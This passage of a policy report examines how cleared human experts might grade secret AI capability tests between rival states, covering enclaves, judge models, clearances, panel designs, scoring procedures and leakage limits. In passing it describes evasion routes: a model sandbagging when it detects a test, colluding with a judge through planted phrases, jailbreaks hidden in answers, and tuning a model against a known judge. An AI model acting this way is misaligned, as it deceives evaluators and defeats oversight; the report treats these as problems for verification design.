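# Cleared human experts as graders of secret AI test answers between rival states

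## Why some secret test answers may need human graders

Cleared human grading is a proposed way to score one state's tests of a rival's AI models. Experts whom a government has vetted and authorised to see particular secrets would read a model's answers in a secure facility and grade them by hand. No public record shows two rival states doing this. The idea comes up because a state may want to know what a rival's models can do, for example in biology or computer intrusion, but neither side wants to hand over its model or its test questions.

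Suppose state A has an AI model and state B has written 200 secret questions to test it. A (or the company in A that built the model) is the model owner, and B is the test owner. B wants to hide the questions because A could learn from them what B knows and fears, some contain hazardous detail, and A could train its model on them before the test. A will not give B the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. A also has reason to guard the answers, because a competitor can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. On 8 September 2026 three US government agencies formally accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models, and China called the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

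The test produces 200 answers that must be scored. Suppose seven experts, three from A, three from B and one from a neutral country, each mark every answer from 0 to 10. That makes 1,400 marks, all from people with clearances and other jobs. Software would be far quicker, so the case for human graders depends on what software can and cannot do here.

### The parts of a test

A capability test is a set of tasks that measures what a model can do, rather than how it tends to behave. For each task, the test owner usually has a reference answer, which is the owner's own solution, and a rubric, which is the written scoring criteria and scale. If the task is to write a protocol for purifying a protein, the rubric might give four points for the right steps in the right order, three for workable temperatures and quantities, and three for anticipating the most likely way the procedure would fail. An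 automated grader is software that scores answers without a person. The simplest graders compare two strings of text. The most flexible is a judge model, a language model that receives the question, the reference answer, the rubric and the tested model's answer, and returns a score, often with reasons.

An enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, protects the material while the test runs. A can load its model and B its questions without either seeing the other's half. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial of this by the UK AI Safety Institute, the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. The enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only the code both parties had approved, and the evaluation took under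 two hours once the model and the questions were in place. The trial was a rehearsal that used a publicly available model, GPT-2, and public biology questions, and Anthropic could read the evaluation code. Evaluators have also run a first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model. Rival states would be a harder setting, because existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements (MIRI, 2026). Even with a perfectly secure enclave, the answers would still have to be graded. If software inside the enclave can score them, only the total has to come out, but a human grader would have to read the answers themselves.

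### What software can score and what it may not

Some answers require almost no judgment to grade. If the question asks for a number, a program can check whether the answer falls within an agreed margin of the reference answer. For a multiple-choice question, it can check whether the two match. For code, the test owner can write checks in advance and count how many the code passes. In each case, the two states can inspect the scoring program line by line and agree on it before the test, and anyone who reruns it on the same answers gets the same score. The states may still dispute whether the reference answer was right or the checks were fair, but they would be arguing about a short document that both could, in principle, give to a referee.

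A laboratory protocol is different because there may be dozens of good ways to reach the same result. A grader therefore learns little from how closely an answer matches the reference, and a protocol that differs in only one step may be useless because of that step. Carrying out the protocol would show whether it works, but that takes a laboratory and perhaps weeks. Where the subject is dangerous, it is also what the test was supposed to help prevent. Someone therefore has to judge from the written protocol whether it would work.

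Research plans are harder to grade in one respect, because their worth may not show for years and good researchers disagree about them beforehand. A reference answer can hinder the grading of a novel argument, because the better the idea is, the less it may resemble what the test owner had in mind. Mathematics is a partial exception. A proof written in the formal language of a proof checker belongs with code, because software can verify each step. Other answers are assessments of a weakness, say in the control system of a power grid. If B has a copy of the system, it can try the attack. If not, a grader has to decide whether the weakness is real, whether an attacker could reach it and how much harm would follow. What B knows about those things may be among the most closely held facts in the exercise.

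Some questions can be moved from one group to the other. B could replace "write the protocol" with twenty multiple-choice questions about the protocol, which software could score. It could also break the rubric into small items, such as whether the answer names a temperature between 2 and 8 degrees, and leave only the items that call for judgement to an expert. Two states that want to avoid grading rooms should probably try these methods first, but both slightly change what the test measures. Picking the right step out of four is easier than producing it unprompted, and a plan can contain every listed ingredient and still be incoherent. The ability to complete long, open-ended work is also a large part of what would worry a rival. MIRI judges that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, which suggests that test owners will not easily find a machine-scorable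 substitute for every question they care about.

### Why a judge model does not settle the matter

A judge model is the obvious candidate for grading the remaining answers. It can mark 200 protocols in minutes, and the parties can delete it afterwards, whereas a human expert would remember the answers. MIRI mentions AI-enabled methods that might conduct evaluations without leaking sensitive data. If the parties trusted each other, the main question would be how closely the model's marks match those of good experts, which experiments can measure. Rivals must each trust the model's origin as well as its competence.

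To detect that a protocol would fail at the ninth step, an AI judge needs about as much expertise as the model that wrote it, and perhaps more. A weak judge would give high scores to fluent nonsense. But a judge strong enough for the job is likely to be one of its owner's best models. This brings back the original problem, because the owner will not want to place it where a rival might extract it.

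The judge's origin is a harder problem. Suppose A and B have agreed that an average score of 6 or more on the 200 answers counts as a dangerous level of ability. A wants a low average, while B may want a high one if it is looking for grounds for a complaint. Suppose also that the judge comes from B and that fair grading would give an average of 5.8. If the judge adds a quarter of a point to each answer, the average rises to 6.05 and A's model crosses the threshold, although no single mark looks odd. A larger test would not help, because the bias in the average stays the same however many answers there are. Random errors, by contrast, largely cancel. If the judge also makes random errors with a typical size of 2 points per answer, they leave an uncertainty of about 2/√200, or 0.14 points, in the average over 200 independent answers.

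If A supplied the judge, B would have the same worry in reverse. B would also worry that A could train its model to work a harmless-looking phrase into its answers, and train the judge to mark those answers down.

If the judge belonged to neither side, such as a model with public weights, both states could try it on as many sample answers as they liked. But A's engineers could also tune their model against it until dangerous answers received low marks. Keeping the judge secret until the day of the test would prevent this tuning, but it would also prevent the states from inspecting the judge beforehand. Even with the weights, neither state could be sure how the judge would mark an answer unlike any that state had tried.

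It seems more promising for each state to bring its own AI judge and compare the marks. Where the two judges agree within a point, the states could accept the average and send only the remaining answers to people. The judges can make the same mistakes, particularly if they were trained on much the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But the arrangement could cut the number of answers people have to grade from 200 to a few dozen, which would be the contested ones.

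A human grader's origin matters too, since an expert from B may lean towards B. But states have long experience of dealing with the other side's people, and no comparable experience with a rival's software. They have sent their own people to meet the other side's, asked for written reasons, and guessed how a person with a given employer and nationality is likely to err.

### Clearance and need to know

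The experts would need security clearances because they would have to read secrets. A clearance is a government's decision to trust a person with secrets up to a certain level, usually made after investigating the person's background, finances and foreign contacts. The United States uses three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret), and China has its own three-level scheme. To read a particular secret, a cleared person must also have a "need to know", which means that their current work requires that information. For example, a biologist with the highest clearance would have no need to read B's questions about power grids.

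Allies often sign agreements to honour each other's clearances, but rivals do not, because a clearance is largely a judgement about loyalty to the state that grants it. The more carefully B has checked that an expert is loyal to B, the more A should expect that expert to report back to B. The threat of punishment would not deter this. B can imprison its own expert for revealing B's questions to A, but it has no motive to punish the same expert for telling B how A's model works, and might well reward them.

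Every grader of the 200 answers needs two permissions. B has to approve access to the questions, the rubric and the reference answers, and A has to approve access to what its model wrote. Each state's three experts can get their own state's approval in the ordinary way, but the neutral member starts with neither. No existing clearance covers both sets of material, so the two states would have to create a joint permission, limited to particular people and answers, and decide what happens to someone who breaks its terms.

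### The state of US–China talks

The United States and China make the world's most powerful AI models, and they have begun to talk about the risks. Their leaders discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok. China's commerce ministry says the first session took place during trade consultations in the United States in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and another round of the dialogue in November, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The reported terms include no agreement to test each other's models.

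The closest the talks have come to this subject is a remark by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. In early November he expected the two sides to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods falls well short of having one side's models take the other side's tests. Even sharing methods may have been mainly on the American agenda, since EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary did not list checks on models before release.

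In October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media outlet of China's state broadcaster, published an account of the agenda, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Citing a person involved in the negotiations, it listed common standards for classifying AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and a larger role for other countries. The classification standards matter for grading because two states cannot write a rubric for dangerous answers until they agree on what is dangerous. Yuyuan Tantian treats a shared definition of "major risk" as the precondition for any further coordination.

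It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate session. EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not announced a separate date as of 17 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, where Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent then said that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions a separate session of the dialogue or any testing of models.

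An incident channel is also a much smaller request than a grading room. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University whom Lim and Kok quote, argues that the two sides don't need to build strategic trust before setting up an alert system. Mutual testing with human graders would need at least enough trust for each state to let the other's experts read material it withholds from most of its own officials. In the EconoTimes report, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warns that distrust could hinder even those. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

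## Proposals for joint and neutral grading panels

Published plans for checking compliance with AI agreements rely mostly on hardware, and use people where rivals could not yet trust it. These people would watch tests, read code or decide whether a state has kept to a rule, but the plans do not have them mark open-ended answers. The plans do cover part of what a grading room would need, such as a site that both rivals can guard and a limit on what leaves it.

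### People as a substitute for secure hardware

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) mainly propose using an enclave to let one state test another's models without either side giving up its secrets. Because they doubt that current chips are secure enough, they also list options that rely less on hardware security.

In the simplest proposal, international inspectors sit beside the model owner's researchers and watch them run the tests. This would improve on letting developers report their own results, which Scher and Thiergart think gives very little confidence. If the states seriously distrust the hardware, inspectors could help run the tests, with access to the code. Deciding how much to show them is hard, because inspectors who see enough to be sure that the right model is answering may also learn how it works.

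Another option is a mutually trusted data center, a site where both states think the model and the test questions are very unlikely to leak. The model owner also could not fake the results there. The protection would come partly from better chips and partly from simpler measures, such as capping how much data can leave and employing onsite staff who have little outside contact. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a center would take one to six years to develop. Low-tech versions could come sooner but would need more political will.

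They also suggest having inspectors live on site, with limited communication with their home country, while they read a data center's code to learn what its permitted work looks like from outside. This arrangement would also suit graders, because a grader who cannot contact home until the marking ends cannot ask for instructions on a difficult answer.

Instead of using inspectors, the two states could jointly build an "evaluations bot", an AI system that would test each side's models inside a trusted data center. It could adapt its tests as a human tester would, then report only the result. Joint design would ease concerns about who built the judge model, since both states could look for hidden functions while they built it. But a bot capable enough for the work might not be trustworthy. It would also have to resist jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to make a model break its rules, because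 an answer from A's model could contain one.

Scher and Thiergart favour technical methods in the long run, because engineers can design them to pose very little risk to either side's secrets, while people who work for a foreign government are harder to trust. They are less sure about tests that require close access to a model, such as retraining it to bring out hidden abilities. Specifying in advance everything that software may do in such a test is complicated, so inspectors in a well-guarded data center may be the better choice.

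Scher and Thiergart's nearest equivalent to a grading room is a proposal for monitoring models in use. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, would flag forbidden inputs and outputs. A multinational committee, working with no outside network connection, could then examine the flagged material. Scher and Thiergart call human or similar checks critical because the classifier will make mistakes, and they admit that checking without leaks may be difficult. The committee would read a rival model's actual output, as graders would, but it would only decide whether the output was permitted.

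Other plans divide the work differently between software and people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that AI reviewers read a company's code and pass only findings about compliance to human inspectors, and that verification authorities place full-time auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. Sending people to a site is feasible today, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

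### Assessors and auditors

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, comes closest to describing a cleared grader. Its "assessor" is a person who uses special access to information to judge whether a state is complying with an agreement. According to the paper, the inspecting state may trust a fully automated check less than a person who also has the automated tools, but the inspected state may fear that the person will remember or pass on more than the agreement requires.

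Harack and colleagues give four possible uses for human assessors. They could fill in until automated tests are good enough, make an overall judgment that narrow checks cannot, look for faults in the automated results, or step in when those results look wrong or the inspecting state disputes them. The first two apply directly to answers that software cannot yet grade. Harack and colleagues doubt that people would add much when the material is a whole model or a training data set, which can run to petabytes. They are more hopeful about shorter items, and an expert can certainly read a two-page laboratory protocol.

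The assessors would work in a neutral data center that both states monitor. The inspected state would have to approve what each assessor sees, and the assessor would send both states a single yes or no for each judgment. Harack and colleagues leave open how to send it safely, but one of their suggestions is a flag visible from far outside the building. Afterwards, assessors might have to agree not to work for any state or major AI company for some years. In extreme cases they might live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

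This kind of assessor decides whether something complies, without a rubric or a scale. Harack and colleagues mostly reserve the word "evaluation" for tests that run with no human input. Judging compliance as yes or no can be just as hard as giving a mark out of ten, but it hides disagreements that a scale would reveal. Two assessors who would have given a protocol 6 and 9 might both call it dangerous.

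*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares fixed software tests with human auditors and AI auditors. The designers of fixed tests must foresee what the inspected state might do. Human auditors can devise a new test after seeing the result of the last one, but each intermediate result they send out reveals a little more information. The states could limit this by keeping the results very short, or by isolating auditors who volunteer for it. An AI auditor could adapt in the same way, and its operators could wipe its memory afterwards. In 2025, Baker, Kulp and colleagues thought it unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough. Capability is a smaller obstacle now, but the security problems remain.

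This comparison concerns who should run tests, not how an auditor should mark an open-ended answer. Baker and colleagues also leave the quality of the tests and the design of institutions outside their main scope. They note a trade-off that matters for staffing. An inspected state may more readily believe that a third party is acting in good faith, but a third party may take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services.

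### Three ways to staff the room

Arms control offers a precedent for deciding which states or institutions should supply the graders. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied who supplied the inspectors under 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47% of the time. A test between A and B would be bilateral, so precedent favours graders from the two states. But the precedent may be weak, because some of those inspectors only had to establish whether an object or substance was present, whereas graders would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

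The choice for the grading room is between the test owner's own graders, a joint panel and a neutral panel. The terms below are one plausible version of each. The rules on vetoes and payment are illustrative and do not come from a published plan.

| | B's own graders | Joint panel | Neutral panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | B | A and B appoint three each and choose one neutral together | A third country or international body, from names both states accept |
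| Who may veto | A may reject individuals, such as known intelligence officers | Each state may reject some of the other's nominees, and either may reject the neutral | Either state may reject anyone |
| Who pays | B | Each state pays its own graders and half of the other costs | Both states pay equal shares into a fund before the test |
| What A takes on trust | B's graders mark fairly and keep A's answers to themselves | B's graders keep A's answers to themselves, and the neutral is fair | The neutrals are competent and do not work for B |
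| What B takes on trust | The answers really come from A's model | A's graders keep B's questions to themselves, and the neutral is fair | The neutrals are competent and do not work for A |

B's own graders are the easiest to arrange, and they keep B's reference answers within B. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has a similar structure on a larger scale, with the United States and China each running an independent verification effort. With only B's graders, though, A has no reason to believe the marks. This matters little if B only wants to know for itself how worried to be. But if A must stop using the model after an average mark of 6, A needs some way to contest the result, and it probably needs its own people present at the grading to do so.

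A joint panel with three graders from each state and one neutral member lets each state watch the other's graders. If state B's graders mark a poor protocol as dangerous, state A's graders can object immediately and explain why. But A's experts must read B's questions and B's experts must read A's answers, so each state exposes secrets to its rival. If the two states' graders split three to three on a disputed answer, the neutral member decides it alone, so the states would probably argue more over who fills that seat than over the other six.

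With a neutral panel, no nationals of either rival see the material. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make a similar case for an international secretariat, whose findings would be harder to dismiss as politically motivated. A neutral panel would fit the neutral data center that Harack and colleagues propose, where a third country or an international institution has control and nothing enters or leaves unless both rivals agree. They suggest several sites in different countries, so that no host can win concessions by threatening to close the only one. They think construction could start now, although some of the security problems have no publicly known solution.

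Baker and colleagues mention an intermediate arrangement in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. B could hire graders in the same way. This would be quicker than creating an international body, but A might doubt the graders' neutrality because B would be paying them.

### Finding neutral experts

Neutral experts are scarce because the job requires rare knowledge as well as independence. A grader must be able to find the flaw in a protocol that a leading AI model wrote, perhaps on a subject that a few dozen laboratories study. Many people who can do that will have trained in A or B, hold grants from one of them or have co-authors there. Others live in countries that depend on A or B for weapons, chips or trade. These ties don't prove that an expert is biased, but a state that dislikes the result can cite them to dispute it.

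Pay makes the shortage worse. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Biologists cost less than AI engineers, but possible restrictions on their later employment could deter them too. A ban on working for any state would rule out many universities and public laboratories, where the experts have their careers. The longer the ban, the more the panel would have to rely on people close to retirement.

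The states could relax the requirement by accepting neutrals who know the field generally and letting each side's specialists argue in front of them, as expert witnesses do before a judge. The neutrals would then only have to follow the arguments, not come up with them. But a generalist may side with the specialist who explains things better, even when that specialist is wrong.

### A procedure for the 200 answers

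The joint panel of seven serves as the example here because it needs the most elaborate procedure. Suppose that all 200 of B's questions ask for biology protocols, and that the agreed danger threshold is again an average of 6. Having all seven graders mark every answer only makes sense if the questions come from one field, so a test that also covered power grids would need a second panel with its own neutral. Three parts of the procedure come from Harack and colleagues: the jointly monitored site, the inspected state's consent to what people see, and the minimal release of results. The agreement on a rubric, the striking of graders, the scoring, the reconciliation and the appeals illustrate how two states might handle the remaining steps.

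A and B first agree on the rubric, using questions that neither needs to hide. They write 20 sample questions, have a public model answer them, and ask experts from both sides to mark the answers separately. Suppose one answer is a nearly perfect protocol that would fail at the ninth step because of a wrong salt concentration. One expert gives it 8 because almost everything is right, and another gives it 2 because it would not work. The states might then adopt a rule that caps a protocol with a fatal error at 3. A would welcome this rule if only its own model were being tested, since A wants that model to get low marks. But if B's model will later take A's test under the same rubric, neither state gains much from a rule that is too harsh or too lenient.

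The secret questions also come with reference answers and marking notes, which A cannot inspect in advance. B can give A a hash of the whole file before the test, so that B cannot adjust them unnoticed after seeing what A's model wrote. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It reveals practically nothing about a long text, but any later change to the text would produce a different hash. Scher and Thiergart describe this kind of commitment for other declarations between states. A matching hash proves that the file is unchanged, but not that the reference answers are right or that the questions fit the agreed rubric. On the second point, Harack and colleagues ask whether public tests could help confirm what a secret test measures.

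Next the states choose the graders. Each nominates six people for its three seats, and the other may strike up to three without giving a reason. For the neutral seat, they draw up a list of nine names and take turns striking one until a single name is left. If the states' preferences are exactly opposed, each removes the four candidates it likes least and the middle one remains. This works well when all nine are qualified. If only three people in the world qualify, the other six on the list will be unqualified, and the strikes may remove all three experts. A state could also strike the other side's most capable nominees, which is an argument for allowing only a few strikes.

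The test then runs in the enclave, which digitally signs each answer so the graders' computers can confirm where it came from. The grading room has no network connection, so one courier brings the encrypted answers and another brings the key. Harack and colleagues describe this kind of delivery for isolated data centers. They also require the inspected state to consent to what assessors see. If A could read the answers first and approve them one by one, it could withhold the most alarming ones, so it should consent to the release of all 200 before the model runs.

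Baker and colleagues propose a jointly secured computing cluster whose division of labour could also be useful for guarding a grading room. The inspecting side provides and operates the machines, while the inspected side controls the outer room, blocks radio signals and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device. They concede that bribery could still defeat these measures. In a grading room, both states would have secrets to protect, so each would want to search the other's people at the door.

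Each grader marks the answers alone, in a different random order, with control answers hidden among them. The grader records a mark and a short written reason for each answer, and the system locks both before anyone can see a colleague's marks. Otherwise, the three graders from one state could match each other's marks without discussing the protocol.

After grading, the panel reviews the answers on which it disagrees. Suppose A's graders give a protocol 3, 4 and 3, B's give it 7, 8 and 7, and the neutral grader gives it 5. Their written reasons show that they disagree about whether an enzyme survives a day at room temperature. The panel may be able to settle this factual question from published data. If B's evidence is secret, its graders must either reveal it or concede the point. A workable rule would be to discuss any answer whose highest and lowest marks are more than 3 points apart.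 Graders could then change their marks if they wrote down why, and the original marks would stay on file so that a reviewer could check whether one side always gave way. The method for combining the final marks is a separate choice that can also limit or increase national bias.

The room then releases only what the states agreed to release. At the strictest setting, this is one bit, which shows whether the average reached 6. Releases are limited because a dishonest grader could use the marks to send a message. One grader's 200 marks, each with 11 possible values, can carry up to 200 × log₂ 11, or about 690 bits, enough for about 85 characters of text. One bit for the whole test leaves almost no room for such a message, but the states also learn very little from it, because averages of 5.9 and 2 both produce a "no". The states might prefer to release the average to the nearest whole point,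 which reveals slightly more and gives some warning as a model approaches 6.

The answers, marks and written reasons should be kept long enough for an appeal. They could stay in the room under two locks for 30 days, with each state holding one key, and then be destroyed while both states watch. Harack and colleagues expect that each state might keep the right to wipe every device in a neutral data center in case of a physical attack. If the room is part of such a center, a state that had just lost could use this right to destroy the evidence. The agreement could discourage this by providing that the result stands if the losing side wipes the records early.

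Appeals work best on narrow grounds, such as a grader's undisclosed tie to one side, a mix-up in the answers or an incorrect reference answer. A general complaint that the marks were too high is much harder to resolve. Suppose a second panel re-marks 20 answers and its marks typically differ from the first panel's by 2 points in either direction. The average difference has an uncertainty of 2/√20, or about 0.45 points, so the review could not detect a bias of a quarter of a point. Re-marking all 200 answers would reduce the uncertainty to 0.14 points, but a quarter-point bias would still not meet the usual standard of statistical proof. A second panel is therefore useful for catching gross errors but not for settling close results, and it exposes the secrets to more people.

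### What the graders cannot establish

Even perfect graders cannot tell whether the answers they receive came from the model that A actually uses. A mutually trusted data center does not solve this problem, because A still chooses which model to bring. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing hashes of the model's weights and code from the test with hashes from later use, and they estimate that this method needs one to four years of development. Developers often change a model between giving it to outside testers and releasing it, so the states would also have to agree on how much change to allow.

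The panel also can't be sure that the model showed its full ability. Suppose A's model could average 7, but A has trained it to make small, fatal mistakes whenever a question looks like part of a test. The panel correctly gives its answers an average of 5.8, and the room outputs "no". Scher and Thiergart warn that this deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, may be impossible to rule out for sufficiently advanced systems. An experienced grader might suspect it when a protocol combines brilliant design with a beginner's error. But models that aren't sandbagging also make uneven mistakes, so the suspicion would justify more testing, not a different mark.

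A model may also underperform because the testers did not try hard enough. One attempt at each of 200 fixed questions shows less of what a model can do than a week of trying different prompts, giving it tools and retraining it. That work requires people with access to the model itself, such as the inspectors in a trusted data center or the human auditors that Baker and colleagues describe. They would need different skills from the graders, and A would have to show them much more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes an assessment that the most demanding audits, which combine surprise visits with tests designed to detect active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

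The graders cannot say whether an average of 6 is the right threshold. Baker and colleagues caution that a rule based on a test score may not capture the harm that governments want to prevent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so the threshold would also need regular revision.

B can look for other evidence that A has a stronger model than the one it submitted. Scher and Thiergart suggest using national intelligence to watch for unexplained economic or military gains. They expect this to work less well for cyber operations and the development of better AI, two of the most important uses of a secret model.

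## What graders would see and what they could remember

Graders have to read secret material to mark it, and they cannot be made to forget what they learn. That knowledge counts as exposure whether or not anyone later misuses it. The two states can reduce the exposure by showing graders less, or limit the damage by restricting what graders take away and what they do afterwards. Most of these measures make the marks less accurate.

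### What each item reveals

Six items could appear on a grader's screen, including a reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards its answer, and a tool log, which records the searches, programs and commands the model ran in the process.

| Item | Whose secret | What a reader could learn | Can graders do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | B's | What B fears, and sometimes what B knows | Rarely |
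| Reference answer | B's | How well B can solve the problem | Often, if they know the subject well enough |
| Rubric and marking notes | Mostly B's | Which step B considers decisive | Sometimes for the notes, but not for the rubric |
| Model's answer | A's | What A's model can do, and any hazardous knowledge in the text | No |
| Reasoning trace | A's | How A's model approaches problems | Usually |
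| Tool log | A's | What software and data A has connected to the model | Usually, if the answer is a written plan |

If one of B's questions asks how a customer might get past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on their orders, A's graders learn that B worries about those checks. If the question mentions a particular gap, they also learn that B knows about it. The whole set reveals more than any single question. If 60 of the 200 questions are about production and only two are about storage, A can guess which stage B regards as the main obstacle. B could make this pattern less clear by adding decoy questions, but 50 decoys would add 350 marks to the graders' 1,400.

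Hiding the question from the graders achieves little, because they can usually infer it from a two-page protocol. It also makes grading less accurate. If B asked for a method that works with school laboratory equipment, a grader who never saw that condition could give full marks to an answer that needs a million-dollar machine.

A's experts can learn an unpublished step from B's reference answer, or see from a clumsy answer that B is behind. The marking notes may be the most sensitive text because they are so short. A note to give no marks unless the answer changes the buffer at step nine could reveal the one fact that took B's scientists years to discover.

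B wrote the questions, so it can decide beforehand which secrets to show, but A doesn't know what its model will write. If the model finds a new route to a dangerous product, B's three graders learn it on the same day as A's. Making A commit to releasing all 200 answers before the model runs stops it from hiding the alarming ones, but also from keeping such a discovery secret. The states could instead let one of A's graders read the answers first and withhold a few, with each withheld answer counting as a 10. Since A wants a low average, it would withhold only what it badly needed to keep secret. Withholding five answers that would have scored 6 would raise the average by 0.1 points.

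A has good reason to withhold the reasoning traces and tool logs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, studies how developers could protect the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. Its examples include the software scaffolding around a model and methods that make it reason step by step, and a log or trace might reveal parts of both. A trace could also contain dangerous ideas that the model tried but left out of its answer.

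Graders can mark a written protocol without either item, since whether it works doesn't depend on how the model arrived at it. They would be less likely to notice if the model had underperformed on purpose. Software in the enclave could at least search the log for signs of outside help and report only whether it found any. If the task is to break into a simulated network, though, the log may be the only proof that the model succeeded.

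The answers may also reveal something about how A built the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders can sometimes infer part of a model's architecture from its outputs and response times. Delivering the answers in one batch, without timings, would remove some of that information.

### The official result and human memory

A pass or fail for the whole test releases at most 1 bit of information, and one agreed mark for each of the 200 answers releases at most about 690 bits in total. A result that everyone expected releases less.

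If the answers average 500 words, each grader reads 100,000 words, not counting the questions and marking notes. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so the answers contain about 600,000 bits. A grader who remembered one word in a thousand would leave with 100 words, or about 600 bits, which is nearly as much information as the full list of marks contains.

The comparison still understates the problem, because bits measure how many different messages someone could send, not how much harm a message could do. Most of the 100,000 words will be textbook material, but a seven-word instruction such as "Use half the salt at step nine" may be the whole secret, so no limit on the number of remembered words would be safe.

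A developer can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that know-how is harder to contain because it also exists in documents, conversations and people's heads, and one person can memorise a small idea. They found no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Participants in their workshop thought someone could have leaked it in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

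This evidence is the judgement of twenty specialists, not a count of real leaks. They considered approaches to people a greater threat than attacks on computers. They thought that even the weakest attacker in the study, an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, could exploit former employees. The strongest attackers are states that can put 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion into a single operation.

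Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write about companies defending themselves against outsiders. In a joint panel, though, three of the seven readers already work for the rival state, so it can ask them what they saw without having to bribe or trick them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that a stolen technique is of little use to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, but a rival with its own leading models has all of these.

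### Showing the graders less

B could withhold its reference answers and rely on the graders' own expertise. Suppose 20 of the 200 protocols contain a fatal flaw that only B's reference answers reveal. Graders who miss it give those protocols an 8, when the agreed cap for a fatal error is 3. A model that should have averaged 5.8 then averages 6.3, so B's secrecy makes A's model look more dangerous than it is. Graders could also make the opposite error by marking down an unfamiliar method that B knows to work.

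As a compromise, B could open its reference answers only for protocols on which the graders disagree. If there were 30 of these, 170 reference answers would stay sealed. But if all seven graders missed the same flaw, they wouldn't disagree about it, and the reference answer would stay sealed. Control answers with similar flaws, chosen from research that B can safely reveal, would show how often this happens.

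Another way to limit exposure is to split each answer between graders. Security specialists call this compartmentalisation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting know-how. The protein rubric has three criteria: the order of the steps, the temperatures and quantities, and the likely failures. Three pairs of graders, each with one person from A and one from B, could take one criterion each, and the neutral could settle disagreements.

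But many serious mistakes involve more than one criterion. A temperature may suit the enzyme in step four but ruin the material left over from step three, and a grader who sees only a list of temperatures can't know that. Each criterion would also get two marks instead of seven. If the graders' errors are independent, the random error in the average mark would be about 1.9 times as large (√(7/2)).

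Splitting also protects less here than it would inside a company, where the usual fear is a single leaker, because B can question all three of its graders when they come home and put the pieces back together. Splitting works better with a neutral panel whose members live in different countries and have no common employer.

Redaction removes the most sensitive details, which are often the ones that decide the mark. If a protocol fails because of its salt concentration and A has blacked out the concentrations, the graders cannot find the fault. Software could replace each figure with a note on whether it falls within B's allowed range, much as the information barriers used in arms inspections show only an agreed result. But B would have to foresee every figure that matters, and if it could, software could probably mark those parts of the answer without the graders.

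British courts have had similar difficulty with secret evidence. Sir Duncan Ouseley reviewed their procedures in the UK government's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022) and found that redaction could help but was "rarely at the heart of the matter".

B could also ask about a harmless task that requires the same skill, such as purifying a safe protein that behaves like the dangerous one. The questions would not reveal what B fears, and the answers would contain little hazardous knowledge, though B's graders would still see how capable A's model is. US nuclear officials have taken a related approach by approving a list of risk indicators to share with an AI company.

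A model may do better on a substitute question only because scientists have published more about the safe protein. B could test its own models on both versions and keep the substitutes that get similar marks, but A's model may have learned from different data. Including some secret questions would reduce the effect of poorly matched substitutes. With 150 substitutes and 50 secret questions, each grader would read 25,000 words of sensitive answers instead of 100,000. But with the same typical error of 2 points per answer, the uncertainty in the average mark on the secret questions would be 0.28 points instead of 0.14.

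### Locked rooms and patent bars

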